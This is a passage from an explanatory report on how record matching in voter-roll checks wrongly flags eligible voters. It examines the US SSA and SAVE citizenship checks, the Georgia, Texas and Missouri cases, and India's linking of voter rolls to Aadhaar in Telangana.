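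That last step rejects many genuine applicants. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Accuracy of the Help America Vote Verification Program Responses* (2009) gives examples. Mary Smith fails if a clerk types "Simth". Greg Smith fails if his Social Security record says Gregory, and Mary Jones-Smith fails if hers says Mary Smith. A woman who registers under her married name before telling the agency about her marriage also fails. The agency's other checking services tolerate such differences because they start from all nine digits, which belong to one person. As many as 40,000 people can share the last four digits, so this program depends much more on the name.

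In the 2008 fiscal year, states sent 7.7 million requests to the Help America Vote Verification program, which found no match for 31% of them, compared with 6% to 15% for the Social Security Administration's (SSA) other services. A later audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Monitoring Controls for the Help America Vote Verification Program* (2010), found that states had submitted many voters' details repeatedly. If they resubmitted failed requests more often than successful ones, the 31% rate overstates the share of people affected.

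Typing errors and compound names also account for only about 6% of the 2.4 million failures. The auditors attributed about 83,000 to errors in first names or surnames and 65,000 to compound names. Some applicants may have given false details, but the way each state collected and sent its data probably mattered more, because the results varied so much between states. Nevada had no match for 96% of its requests, compared with 12% for Alabama. In early 2011 the failure rate was 90% in California and 39% nationally, according to FCW's *Many US voter identities don't match SSA data* (2011).

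Some people could not pass the voter check even if they filled in the form correctly. When the agency moved its records from computer cards to tape in 1972, it marked those with certain inconsistencies, and it later designed the check to return "no match" for all of them. About four million records carried the mark. The auditors noticed the problem because the agency accidentally lost the marks for a few months and then restored them, so at least 356 applicants passed the check and later failed it with the same details. The agency had never tested how often the check's results were correct.

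A strict matching rule harms people like Mary Jones-Smith when they register, because their own records disagree. In a search for felons, the same rule would protect her, because the program could not mistake her for a convicted Mary Smith. A loose rule in that search harms people who resemble somebody ineligible, as Willie D. Whiting did.

### Georgia's exact-match rule

Project Vote's *No Match, No Vote* (2010) explains that federal law does not define "match" or "verify", so each state decides what a failed check means. In 2008, Georgia requested nearly two million checks against Social Security records, more than any other state, and 14% of them found no match.

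In 2017 the Georgia legislature wrote an exact-match rule into law. If an applicant's details did not match the licence or Social Security record, the state put the application on hold and gave the applicant 26 months to resolve the difference. In October 2018 the Associated Press reported that about 53,000 applications were on hold and that nearly 70% of them came from Black applicants, in a state whose population was about 32% Black. Brian Kemp, the secretary of state who oversaw the process, was running for governor at the time. His office replied that anyone on the list could still vote by showing photo identification at the polls. It blamed the racial imbalance on a registration group, which it said had submitted careless paper forms for mostly Black applicants. Even if that was true, a clerk's or canvasser's mistake on a form is not evidence of whether the applicant is eligible.

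Civil rights groups sued that month, and the court file includes the SSA Office of the Inspector General's 2009 audit. In 2019 the legislature ended the hold for most applicants. Georgia kept its strict comparison, but applicants who fail the identity check now go onto the roll and show identification before they first vote. Every in-person voter in the state must show photo identification anyway, so a misplaced hyphen now makes little difference to most of them. The state can still hold applications that fail its citizenship check. In a separate case, a federal judge ruled in 2022, after a trial, that Georgia's remaining practices, including exact match, violated neither the Constitution nor the Voting Rights Act.

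## Citizenship checks with the SAVE system

Georgia still holds an application when the applicant fails its citizenship check, and since 2025 many states have run a similar check on people already registered. The United States has no register of citizens to check voter rolls against. Most states ask applicants only to swear that they are citizens, and lying about it is a crime. An election office that wants to check further has to search other agencies' files for signs that a voter is not a citizen. Those files show a person's status as of their last contact with the agency, so an immigrant who has since become a citizen can still look foreign.

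### Licence records in Texas and Alabama

Before 2025, states mostly relied on driver's licence files to check voters' citizenship. An immigrant applying for a licence shows a green card or work visa, and the licence office records it. If she becomes a citizen the next year and registers to vote, the licence file may still show the green card until she renews. A program that compares the file with the voter roll then flags her. Comparing dates could prevent many of these errors. Someone who showed a green card before registering may have naturalised in between, but someone who showed one after registering was almost certainly not a citizen when they registered.

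In 2019 Texas had to abandon a search based on state data because it had flagged thousands of citizens, many of them naturalised, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. Alabama made a similar mistake in August 2024, when its secretary of state, Wes Allen, announced that 3,251 registered voters had at some time received an immigration number from the federal government and told counties to make their registrations inactive. Immigrants who naturalise have normally had such a number, and roughly 2,000 of the 3,251 turned out to be eligible. Allen had started the program 84 days before the general election, during the quiet period, and a federal judge stopped it that October.

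### How the rebuilt system works

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, belongs to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the Homeland Security agency that handles naturalisation. The government created it in 1987 to let benefit offices check applicants' immigration status, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). Election offices could use it too, but seldom did. They had to pay for each search, enter voters one at a time, and supply an immigration number, which they rarely had.

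In March 2025 President Trump ordered Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data, and USCIS launched a new version of SAVE on 22 May. David Jennings, a senior official at the agency, told activists in June that his team had tested and deployed it in two weeks. The new version let offices upload a whole list at no charge and search by Social Security number, and later by its last four digits. By October, state voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries.

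The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) and the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* describe what happens to an uploaded list:

1. The election office fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's first name, last name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. It adds an immigration number if it has one, and uploads the file.
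2. SAVE sends the details to the Social Security Administration, which searches its master file of everyone who has a number. The agency returns whether the number, name and birth date match, whether the person has died, and a citizenship code. "A" means a citizen, and most of the other codes stand for kinds of foreign national. Some records have no code, only a mark that the person was born abroad.
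3. If the file shows a citizen, the search ends and the office receives the reply "U.S. Citizen". If the details match no record clearly enough, the office receives a request for the full number or other information.
4. If the file matches the voter but does not confirm citizenship, SAVE looks for an immigration number, either in the upload or in the Social Security record. If it finds one, it searches 16 further federal systems. If those do not confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case by hand and can consult paper files.
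5. The office receives a status, such as "U.S. Citizen" or "Lawful Permanent Resident", or a request for more information. The standard agreement with USCIS tells it to contact anyone whom SAVE has not confirmed as a citizen and ask for proof.

If SAVE doesn't find an immigration number in the fourth step, the search stops before it reaches the 16 systems or the analyst, and the office receives a message asking for the number. Most offices can't supply it. The Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* adds that the Social Security Administration often doesn't have it either, so many results depend entirely on that agency's citizenship data. The human review that the government describes is a real safeguard, but only for voters whose immigration number SAVE can find.

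Searching by four digits makes SAVE rely heavily on names, as the Social Security checks on new voters do. The reply may therefore be inconclusive for a married woman whose record has her maiden name, even if she was born in the United States. This shouldn't affect her registration as long as the office treats the reply as a failed search. The Fair Elections Center, a voting rights group, urges close scrutiny of how states interpret SAVE's replies, to protect eligible voters.

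### Why some citizens look foreign

The Social Security Administration learns a person's citizenship status when they apply for a Social Security number. Immigrants often apply soon after they arrive, years before they can naturalise. They don't have to tell the agency they have become citizens until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who arrived at 25 and naturalised at 35 might have no reason to contact the agency again until retirement, so its file would wrongly list them as a foreign national for three decades.

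Better matching cannot correct this. SAVE can find the right person's record, with the right name, birth date and number, and still flag a citizen because the record is out of date. The software made the same kind of error with Tom Reed's winter forwarding address, although his record was recent.

Citizens who were born abroad or who got their citizenship through a parent are harder to confirm. The Washington Times (2026) reported USCIS's account of the citizens its analysts most often misidentify as noncitizens. Some were citizens at birth but were born in another country and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others came to the United States as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent. If their families never updated their records, government databases still list them as green card holders.

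A naturalisation record in another federal system can correct an old Social Security entry. Many people in these two groups have no such record, so even a careful analyst may find nothing to show that they are citizens. The Brennan Center cites a 2018 finding by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that SAVE did not include all naturalised citizens or everyone born abroad to American parents. USCIS has since added data, such as passport records, that can help some of them, but an American who has never applied for a passport or citizenship certificate will still be missing.

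### What the agencies knew

The court record shows that Homeland Security had identified the weakness in the data while states were already using the new system. In internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, the department warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security citizenship data could produce incomplete or false results. It also acknowledged that the changes to SAVE did not comply with the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that limits how federal agencies share personal records. Social Security Administration documents explained that naturalised citizens had no duty to report their new status.

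During an earlier lawsuit over a state law that relied on SAVE, the Fair Elections Center obtained a letter in which the Social Security Administration confirmed that its data were not reliable for checking citizenship, according to the center's *Voting Rights Project*. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan concluded that the agencies had combined citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. She set the new system aside in June 2026, but the Supreme Court let it resume in September. The letter and the ruling show that officials knew of a risk, but not that anyone had measured it before states began to act on the results.

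Brian Broderick, who runs the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, told the Texas Tribune and ProPublica that the system could not always find the latest information on people born abroad. He denied that his agency had been reckless or had skipped testing. In his view, SAVE only tells a state whether the federal government can confirm that someone is a citizen, and the state must decide what to do next. The Justice Department made the same argument to the Supreme Court, adding that SAVE never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen.

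This is a fair description of the replies that ask for more information. It fits the reply "Lawful Permanent Resident" less well, because that describes a noncitizen. Broderick has also said that Homeland Security receives the names of voters flagged as noncitizens for possible criminal investigation. An office that receives a list of flagged voters from the federal government will naturally see it as more than a list of people whose citizenship still needs checking.

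### How many voters SAVE flagged

By January 2026, states had checked 49.5 million registrations, and Homeland Security had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators, according to a USCIS spokesman. Those referrals amount to about one registration in 5,000. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica counted roughly 4,200 flagged voters in seven states with about 35 million registrations combined, or one in 8,300. Utah reviewed more than two million records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 who were probably noncitizens, together about one in 40,000.

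Supporters of stricter checks point out that some noncitizens are registered to vote. Lucas (2026), in *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, counted at least seven states that had found noncitizens on their rolls that year. County officials in Texas agree that some of the people SAVE flagged were ineligible. Staff had registered several of them even though they had ticked a box stating that they were not citizens. Others told clerks that they had misunderstood a question while getting a driver's licence.

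Finding noncitizens on the voter rolls is a reasonable use of a citizenship check, and election offices had long wanted better federal data for it. But the counts include everyone SAVE flagged, including citizens, so they probably overstate how many noncitizens the system found. They also leave out any noncitizens it missed. Both errors affect estimates of how many noncitizens are registered, but only false flags put eligible voters at risk of wrongful removal.

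### Texas

Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through the new SAVE system and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens, or about one voter in 6,600. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without first checking them against the Texas Department of Public Safety's licence records, although that department keeps copies of the citizenship papers people show when they apply. A spokeswoman explained that the office is not an investigative agency.

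Early voting in state and local elections had already begun, and the counties received little guidance. Some waited for more instructions, while others immediately wrote to the voters to ask for proof of citizenship. A voter who didn't reply within 30 days could lose their registration, though not every county removed people for this. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, said she gave people many chances because she didn't want to remove citizens and look "stupid".

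The counties' findings varied widely:

| County | Voters on the list | Identified as citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Erath, Texas | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

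The Missouri figures count voters who dropped off the state's list after a revision. The Texas figures come from licence records, voters' replies and county files. Most of the Texas figures are minimums because nobody established the status of the other people on the list.

SAVE's error rate in Denton County depends heavily on the cases that were never resolved. Staff there settled 26 of the 84 cases. Twelve people proved that they were citizens, including Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and had naturalised years earlier. Fourteen had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens. The status of the other 58 is unknown. SAVE was wrong in 14% of the county's cases if none of those 58 was a citizen, and in 83% if all of them were. The error rate among the settled cases was 46%, but these may not be typical, since citizens with their papers at hand are the most likely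 to reply.

Frank Phillips, who runs elections in Denton County, removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but his "gut feeling" was that most of them were citizens. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica received data from 97 of the 177 counties with flagged voters and found that just over 5% of the people flagged in those 97 had turned out to be citizens. This figure has the same limitation, since it counts people who never opened the letter as if SAVE had been right about them.

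Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, wrote to USCIS in April 2026 to question its data (Contreras, 2026, *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*). On 4 May her office finally asked the Department of Public Safety to check the 2,724 names, which took about six weeks. The Texas Tribune reported that in August the state told counties to immediately reinstate any voter whose licence records already contained proof of citizenship, without waiting for the voter to ask. Christina Adkins, the state elections director, said that some of SAVE's information was inaccurate but most was consistent with the licence records.

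That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a voter showed a green card to get both a Social Security number and a driver's licence, and naturalised later, both files will be wrong about her for the same reason. A passport or naturalisation certificate in a licence file can prove that SAVE made a mistake, but an old green card there doesn't prove that SAVE was right. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that the state's own account of its results, announced in September, showed how error-prone the search had been.

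### Missouri's temporary voting bans

Missouri checked a smaller group, about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to suspect. In early November 2025, USCIS wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent corrected results. Missouri used the corrected data to make its lists for the counties. The lists for seven of the state's ten most populous counties still contained more than 1,200 names combined.

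The secretary of state's office said it would verify the results, but told local officials to bar the flagged voters from voting in the meantime. The office's spokeswoman said state law allows officials to change a voter's status during an investigation, but the laws she cited do not directly address investigations into citizenship. When reporters asked the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the results, he called it a "good point".

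County clerks quickly recognised neighbours and colleagues among the flagged voters. In Boone County, the second registration form that clerk Brianna Lennon looked up had the initials of one of her own staff, who had helped the voter register at his naturalisation ceremony. On its lawyer's advice, the elections board in the city of St. Louis did not change its flagged voters' status. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

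In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133. Zuzana Kocsisova, who was born in Slovakia and had been a citizen since 2019, was no longer on it. The remaining 133 were only potential noncitizens, and the state planned to ask them for proof of citizenship.

USCIS had already given Missouri part of the explanation in December, when a state official asked why a voter whom SAVE had flagged in October now appeared as a citizen. Homeland Security had gained access to passport data between the two searches. USCIS also said that SAVE still couldn't search some of the most accurate citizenship information, held in Homeland Security's own records, without an immigration number, and that improvements could take until March. SAVE was therefore less complete in October than in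 December, so error rates from the two periods aren't directly comparable.

Missouri's error rate was probably also higher than the national one because the state deliberately selected people whose records showed some sign of foreign status. Registered voters in such a group are likely to include many naturalised citizens, who are the hardest people to classify with SAVE.

### The Bipartisan Policy Center's study

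In late 2025 Morse and colleagues, writing for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, called the new SAVE promising but untested. The centre published its own evaluation on 7 December 2026. Using detailed data from four jurisdictions, it found that 22% of the people SAVE had flagged were U.S. citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, put the share at "at least" one in five. The "at least" fits the evidence from Texas, where some flagged citizens never replied.

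The 22% is a share of the voters SAVE flagged, not of all voters checked in the four places, although some accounts of the study can be read as if SAVE had misjudged one American voter in five. In Texas, where SAVE flagged one voter in 6,600, even a 22% error rate would mean about 600 wrongly flagged citizens among 18 million voters. Other estimates of the error rate range from 5% in the Texas counties to 81% in St. Louis County. An early review, Protect Democracy's *DOGE and state voter rolls*, cited reports of up to 17%.

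The centre concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. If up to 78% of its flags are right, it is about as precise as Crosscheck's 2012 list for Iowa was among the pairs that researchers could check. At that rate, an office that cancelled every flagged registration would remove roughly two citizens for every seven noncitizens. Nearly all of those citizens would have been born abroad, because Social Security records rarely make someone born in the United States look foreign.

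Used as a screen, the same system narrows a voter roll too long to check by hand to a list that staff can check. Denton County's staff could look up 84 people in their own files and the licence records, which quickly showed that some were citizens and others were not. This advantage disappears if the office has no other records to consult or leaves all the checking to the voter. A noncitizen and a citizen who is travelling may both fail to answer a letter that asks for proof within 30 days.

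### What the 98% measures

USCIS reports to Congress that SAVE is about 98% accurate. According to the Washington Times, this figure covers manual checks, in which an analyst reviews a case that the databases could not settle. The agency had also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The analysts' 98% accuracy rate is compatible with a 22% error rate among flagged voters because the two percentages describe different groups of people.

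Suppose a state uploads its roll and the Social Security file matches 1,000 voters without confirming that they are citizens. SAVE finds an immigration number for 500 of them, 300 of whom are citizens, and after further searches their cases go to an analyst. The analysts get 98% of these cases right. All ten mistakes involve citizens, so the analysts clear 290 people and flag 210. SAVE finds no immigration number for the other 500 voters. No analyst sees their cases, and the state puts all of them on its list with the 210 flagged voters. If 146 of these 500 are citizens, the list contains 710 names, of whom 156, or 22%, are citizens.

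The analysts' ten mistakes are 2% of the people they reviewed but nearly 5% of the 210 they flagged. The share of flags that are wrong rises with the proportion of citizens among the people checked, and that proportion is much higher on a voter roll than in the benefit applications the government built SAVE to check.

In April, EPIC (2026), a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over SAVE, made a related objection to an accuracy statistic that the federal housing department had cited to support using SAVE for housing benefits. EPIC said the statistic did not measure how well the system verifies citizenship. A 2017 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, examined how USCIS had determined SAVE's accuracy. The Brennan Center reports that the audit found USCIS had too few controls to make sure that offices completed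 the extra checks. Analysts' accuracy doesn't protect voters if offices skip those checks.

### The federal counts of summer 2026

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had identified 250,000 noncitizens on the public voter rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, far more than the states had found. The Trump administration presented the figure as evidence that the rolls contain a large number of ineligible people. If the figure were right, the states' reviews would have missed most of the noncitizens on the rolls.

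The department did not disclose how it had made the count, and election officials in all four states doubted it, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). Those states have roughly 40 million registered voters, so the claim amounts to about six noncitizens per 1,000 voters. At that rate, Texas would have had more than 110,000 noncitizens on its roll instead of 2,724 potential ones. Texas has a large immigrant population, so differences between the states are unlikely to explain the roughly fortyfold gap.

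The phrase "public voter rolls" suggests a possible cause. The rolls that states release to the public omit Social Security numbers. If the department had only those rolls, it must have matched people on details such as names, birth dates and addresses. Its count would then include the kind of coincidental matches that inflated Crosscheck's lists, as well as errors from outdated citizenship records, and would be far too high. This is an inference, because the method remains unpublished.

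In August the department indicated in messages to the states that its figure of 250,000 was preliminary (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026, *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*). Nevada officials announced in September that 185 voters whom the department had identified as noncitizens were all citizens (Rivas, *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*, Democracy Docket). Nevada's check covered only a small part of the department's claim.

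A Homeland Security report that the administration released during Trump's July address on election security claimed that Georgia had about 2,500 noncitizen voters. The Georgia secretary of state's office replied that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the roll (Groves, 2026, *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*). The held applications suggest that the state's screening worked, though supporters of stricter checks can still object that noncitizens should not be applying at all. Some of the applicants may also be naturalised citizens whose old licence records delayed their registration.

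The Census Bureau's report followed in August 2026. The bureau had matched voters with its own data to look for noncitizens who had voted, and Trump promoted the results. The argument for using the bureau is that it has unusually broad population data and long experience linking records. Richer (2026) objected in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the bureau had never before studied whether individual voters were eligible in a particular election or investigated alleged voting crimes. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, called the analysis "laughable" and said nobody can reliably match census data to voter data.

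Becker's objection is too broad if he means matching in general, since researchers have linked whole national voter files with an estimated false-match rate of 0.1%. But when the search is for something this rare, even that rate can produce more false matches than real ones, so the bureau would have to check the citizenship papers of a sample of the people it flagged.

Homeland Security criminal investigators pursued hundreds of the administration's leads in Minnesota. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Joe Teirab, the second-ranking official in the U.S. attorney's office there, told Washington that agents had subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. These figures do not give an error rate for the leads, because some cases may have been unfinished and a noncitizen who registered by mistake may not be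 worth prosecuting. Teirab blamed much of the trouble on the investigation, which he called disorganised, and said the agents did not understand how illegal voting cases work.

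## Linking India's voter rolls to Aadhaar

American election offices often have to match people by name and birth date because no single number identifies every voter. India has come much closer to having one. About 1.34 billion people hold an Aadhaar number, a 12-digit number linked to the holder's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). The ECI first tried to link these numbers to voter roll entries nationwide in 2015. Over the next three years, the roll in the southern state of Telangana shrank by about three million names, and in 2018 many people there went to vote and found their names missing.

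### One number for each voter

The ECI wants Aadhaar numbers mainly to find voters who have moved and registered again without disclosing their old entry, as Kiren Rijiju, then law minister, told the Rajya Sabha (2022), the upper house of parliament. If every entry had an Aadhaar number, software could find likely duplicates by looking for numbers that appear more than once. Anna Brown and her dead namesake in the invented town would have different numbers, so the software would not confuse them.

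The method depends on each entry having the right number. An officer collecting a family's forms might copy a wife's number onto her husband's entry, and software that fills in numbers by comparing names can give a voter the number of somebody with a similar name. For example, a roll of 10 million entries might include 100,000 second entries for people who have moved. If every number is correct, the check finds only those 100,000 genuine pairs. If 1% of entries carry another voter's number, the check also flags roughly 100,000 pairs of different people, and about half of the flags are wrong.

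Matching on Aadhaar numbers finds a duplicate only if both entries have a number. If a random 70% of entries have one, the check finds 49% of the duplicates (0.7 × 0.7). The real share would probably be lower, because a voter who has moved is not there to give a number for the old entry. To find the rest, an election office must either fill in numbers from other databases or treat a missing number as suspicious. Both methods can harm eligible voters who have no Aadhaar, or whose names the two databases spell differently.

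Even a perfectly linked roll would not show who is entitled to vote, because foreigners living in India can get an Aadhaar number but only citizens can vote. In August 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told Parliament that Aadhaar is not proof of citizenship or domicile, according to The Week's *Electors' Aadhaar in enumeration form under SIR is for optional field* (2025).

### The 2015 programme

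The ECI launched the National Electoral Roll Purification and Authentication Programme on 3 March 2015. It aimed to link voters' photo identity cards to their Aadhaar numbers, correct errors and improve the photographs on the roll. Deccan Herald reported that voters could submit their numbers on the commission's website or by calling a state call centre. Booth-level officers were to visit every home between March and June, and the ECI planned to finish by 31 July, according to The News Himachal (2015).

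Many voters received messages warning that they would be removed from the roll if they did not supply their Aadhaar number. The ECI then clarified that linking was voluntary and that it would not refuse anyone an electoral service for declining, as Factly reported.

On 11 August 2015 the Supreme Court, in an interim order, limited the use of Aadhaar to schemes for distributing food grains and cooking fuel. Two days later the Election Commission of India (ECI) told every state to stop collecting Aadhaar numbers and adding them to the roll. Its letter, reproduced in the ECI's *Supreme Court Interim Order on Aadhaar Data Collection* (2015), also barred officials from taking numbers from other government databases or using the ones they already had. The rest of the programme continued, so officials could still remove voters who had died or moved away, but they could no longer use an Aadhaar check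 to find them.

### How Telangana matched its voters

Telangana separated from Andhra Pradesh in 2014, and in 2015 the two states still shared a chief electoral officer, Bhanwar Lal. Officials had tested linking voter rolls to Aadhaar in Hyderabad and Nizamabad districts in 2014, according to The Federal. They also had a shortcut, the State Resident Data Hub, which The News Minute describes as a large state government database, built from a household survey, that holds residents' Aadhaar numbers and other personal details.

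Srinivas Kodali, an independent researcher, obtained the official account of the matching through a request under India's Right to Information Act, and The Hindu published extracts. Lal's office gave the voter roll to the hub, whose software compared each entry with Aadhaar records, ration cards or other departmental data. If the details matched by at least 50%, the software added the person's Aadhaar number to the entry. Otherwise, a booth-level officer was supposed to visit the voter's home.

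The records list four methods for comparing names. Soundex converts a name into a short code based on how it sounds in English. Lakshmi and Laxmi, two spellings of one name, both become L250, but Ramesh, a man's name, and Renuka, a woman's, both become R520. The Levenshtein distance counts the letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Turning Lakshmi into Laxmi takes three changes, but turning Ramesh into Rajesh, a different name, takes only one. The other two methods, which officials called "short and long name" and "string shuffling", probably dealt with initials and with names written in a different order.

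The 50% threshold seems low, though officials did not define the percentage in the published reply. If it meant that half of the details had to agree, two people with the same name in the same district might have passed as a match.

In 2015 officials had linked 84.45% of voters in most of Telangana but only 45% in Greater Hyderabad. According to an April 2018 letter cited by The News Minute, 1.83 crore (18.3 million) voters, or about 71%, had been linked. The News Minute attributes the letter to Andhra Pradesh's chief electoral officer, but those figures imply a roll of about 26 million, roughly the size of Telangana's. Because more than half of Greater Hyderabad's voters were unlinked, the lack of a match there was almost no evidence that an entry was false. Only a home visit could distinguish an absent or invented voter from a real one whose records disagreed.

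### The home visits

Many of those visits apparently did not happen. On 8 August 2015, three days before the court order, Lal wrote to the ECI that the programme was making poor progress in Greater Hyderabad and that staff had not done the door-to-door checks properly. Many residents had complained that no officer had come to their homes. Work had stopped for almost 20 days because nearly all government employees were busy with the Pushkaralu, a Hindu river festival. Lal had also asked the ECI to declare the programme a formal revision of the rolls, which would have put district staff under the ECI's control, but had received no such order.

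This letter is the best evidence against the programme, because the official in charge wrote it at the time and had no reason to exaggerate his own failure. But he reported complaints only from Greater Hyderabad and said there were none from Telangana's other districts, while Firstpost reported that the software had deleted possible duplicates across the state without verification. The letter supports Firstpost's account for some voters in and around the capital, but it does not show how many of the deleted entries belonged to people nobody had visited. The official reply to Kodali maintained that officers had made the visits.

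### How many names disappeared

The figure most often given for Telangana is 30 lakh, or three million, deleted voters. It comes from the change in the size of the roll, which The Hindu reported at several dates:

| Date | Voters on Telangana's roll |
|---|---|
| 2014 general election | 28,165,885 |
| Start of 2015 | 28,437,087 |
| 2016 revision | 26,006,921 |
| Start of 2018 | 25,327,785 |
| 2018 state election | 28,066,331 |

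The roll shrank by 3,109,302 names between the start of 2015 and the start of 2018. Officials must have deleted more names than that, because they were also adding new voters. But the deletions include people who had died, moved away or registered twice, and the period runs for more than two years after the linking stopped. By the 2016 revision the net fall was 2.4 million. The Wire reported that officials had already deleted about 3 million names when the Supreme Court intervened in August 2015, which fits the totals only if they had added several hundred thousand voters in the same months.

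Activists of Swecha, a free-software group, also claimed that linking had excluded nearly 55 lakh (5.5 million) voters in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh together. Telangana's net fall accounts for a little over half of that total. There is much less evidence on Andhra Pradesh, though in 2021 Kodali uploaded four volumes of files on how officials there ran the programme to the Internet Archive, as *Aadhaar Voter ID Linkage in AP* (2015). The 55 lakh total does not distinguish between voters whom officials removed after an Aadhaar check and those they removed for other reasons.

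Rajat Kumar, who became Telangana's chief electoral officer after the split from Andhra Pradesh, defended the deletions. He said that perhaps fewer than 5% of the deleted voters had registered again, so most of the deletions must have been genuine. Even 5% of three million would be 150,000 people. The percentage also leaves out wrongly deleted voters who never noticed or gave up trying to register again, just as successful appeals understated the errors in Miami-Dade County's felon list.

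Kumar also said that 26 lakh (2.6 million) new voters had joined the roll before the 2018 election and another 17 lakh (1.7 million) afterwards. Some of them may have been deleted voters who re-registered using the form for new voters. Officials could not know how many without comparing the new entries with the deleted ones, so the true share of wrongful removals remains unknown. Even if the share was small, as Kumar believed, it could involve a great many people.

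### Missing names in December 2018

When Telangana elected its state assembly in December 2018, many people in Greater Hyderabad who had voted in 2014 found that they were no longer on the roll. Firstpost put the number across the state in the lakhs, or hundreds of thousands, which is too imprecise to use as a count. The commission admitted a mistake, according to a headline in The Wire. That admission supports the voters' complaints but does not show that Aadhaar matching caused the removals, because the ECI had carried out another intensive revision of the roll since 2015 and either exercise could have removed a particular voter.

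Some of those who could not vote went to the High Court in Hyderabad. Months later, NewsClick reported that campaigners complained the court had yet to give them justice. Kodali filed his own petition there, asking that the ECI disclose the algorithms it uses to prepare the rolls, according to The Leaflet's *Srinivas Kodali*. In October 2026, his opinion article *Beyond ‘cleaning’ voter rolls* argued that the commission had still made very little of this public.

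Because the ECI never told states to delete the data from the 2015 programme, Telangana kept it. The Reporters' Collective, an investigative news organisation, found that the state later used voters' details and photographs in a face-matching service that checked whether pensioners were still alive. The service drew on the data of 2.16 million voters between March 2019 and July 2021. After Kodali complained in August 2025, the state's chief electoral officer confirmed that the data had been used this way and wrote that his office had not known about it.

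### The 2021 amendment and Form 6B

Parliament gave linking a legal basis in December 2021. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Election Laws (Amendment) Act, 2021* (2021) allows electoral registration officers to require Aadhaar numbers from new applicants to establish their identity, and from people already on the roll to confirm their entries and find duplicates. The Act forbids officers to reject an application or delete an entry because someone cannot supply the number, but this protection applies only to people with "sufficient cause", which the Act leaves the government to define.

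That protection does not clearly cover voters who have an Aadhaar number but do not want to share it. The government's June 2022 rules are less strict, and under them existing voters "may" supply their number on a new form, Form 6B. The Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi (2022), promised voters that submission was voluntary and that nobody would be removed from the roll for declining. Anyone unable to give a number could submit one of eleven other documents instead. But several of the new registration forms let applicants only give the number or declare that they did not have one, so someone who had a number and wished to keep it private could not truthfully choose either.

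G. Niranjan took the matter to the Supreme Court. The court's order of 18 September 2023 records the ECI's assurance that the Aadhaar number was not mandatory under the 2022 rules and that it was considering changes to the forms to make this clear (*G. Niranjan versus Election Commission of India & Anr*, 2023). The judges closed the case because of that statement, without deciding whether the Act itself allows officers to insist on the number. A separate challenge to the Act was still pending then, according to LiveLaw (2023).

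By December 2022, more than 54 crore (540 million) of nearly 95 crore (950 million) voters had supplied their Aadhaar numbers, Editorji reported, and the minister confirmed that they could not withdraw their consent. By the time of the 2023 order, the commission had uploaded 66.23 crore (662 million) numbers, covering about 70% of the electorate. In Telangana, only 47% of voters had linked their numbers when The Siasat Daily's *Telangana* reported on the voluntary drive. The Ministry of Law and Justice (2023) extended the deadline for submitting numbers by a year, to 31 March 2024.

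These numbers should be more reliable than the ones Telangana's software filled in, because voters supply them. A voter who submits Form 6B online can prove that the number is theirs by entering a code sent to their phone. But voters may skip that step or submit the form on paper, so the commission would have to check many of the numbers before using them to find duplicates.

### Whether linking would find the duplicates

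The ECI's strongest argument is the size of the task. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar has said that India has 97 crore (970 million) voters and that about eight crore (80 million) names on the rolls change every year. At that rate, even if only a small share of people forget to cancel an old entry, the rolls will contain millions of duplicates. The Siasat Daily reported that officials had deleted 1,025,987 entries in Telangana because their photographs resembled those on other entries. If most were true duplicates, duplicates made up about 3% of the state's roll.

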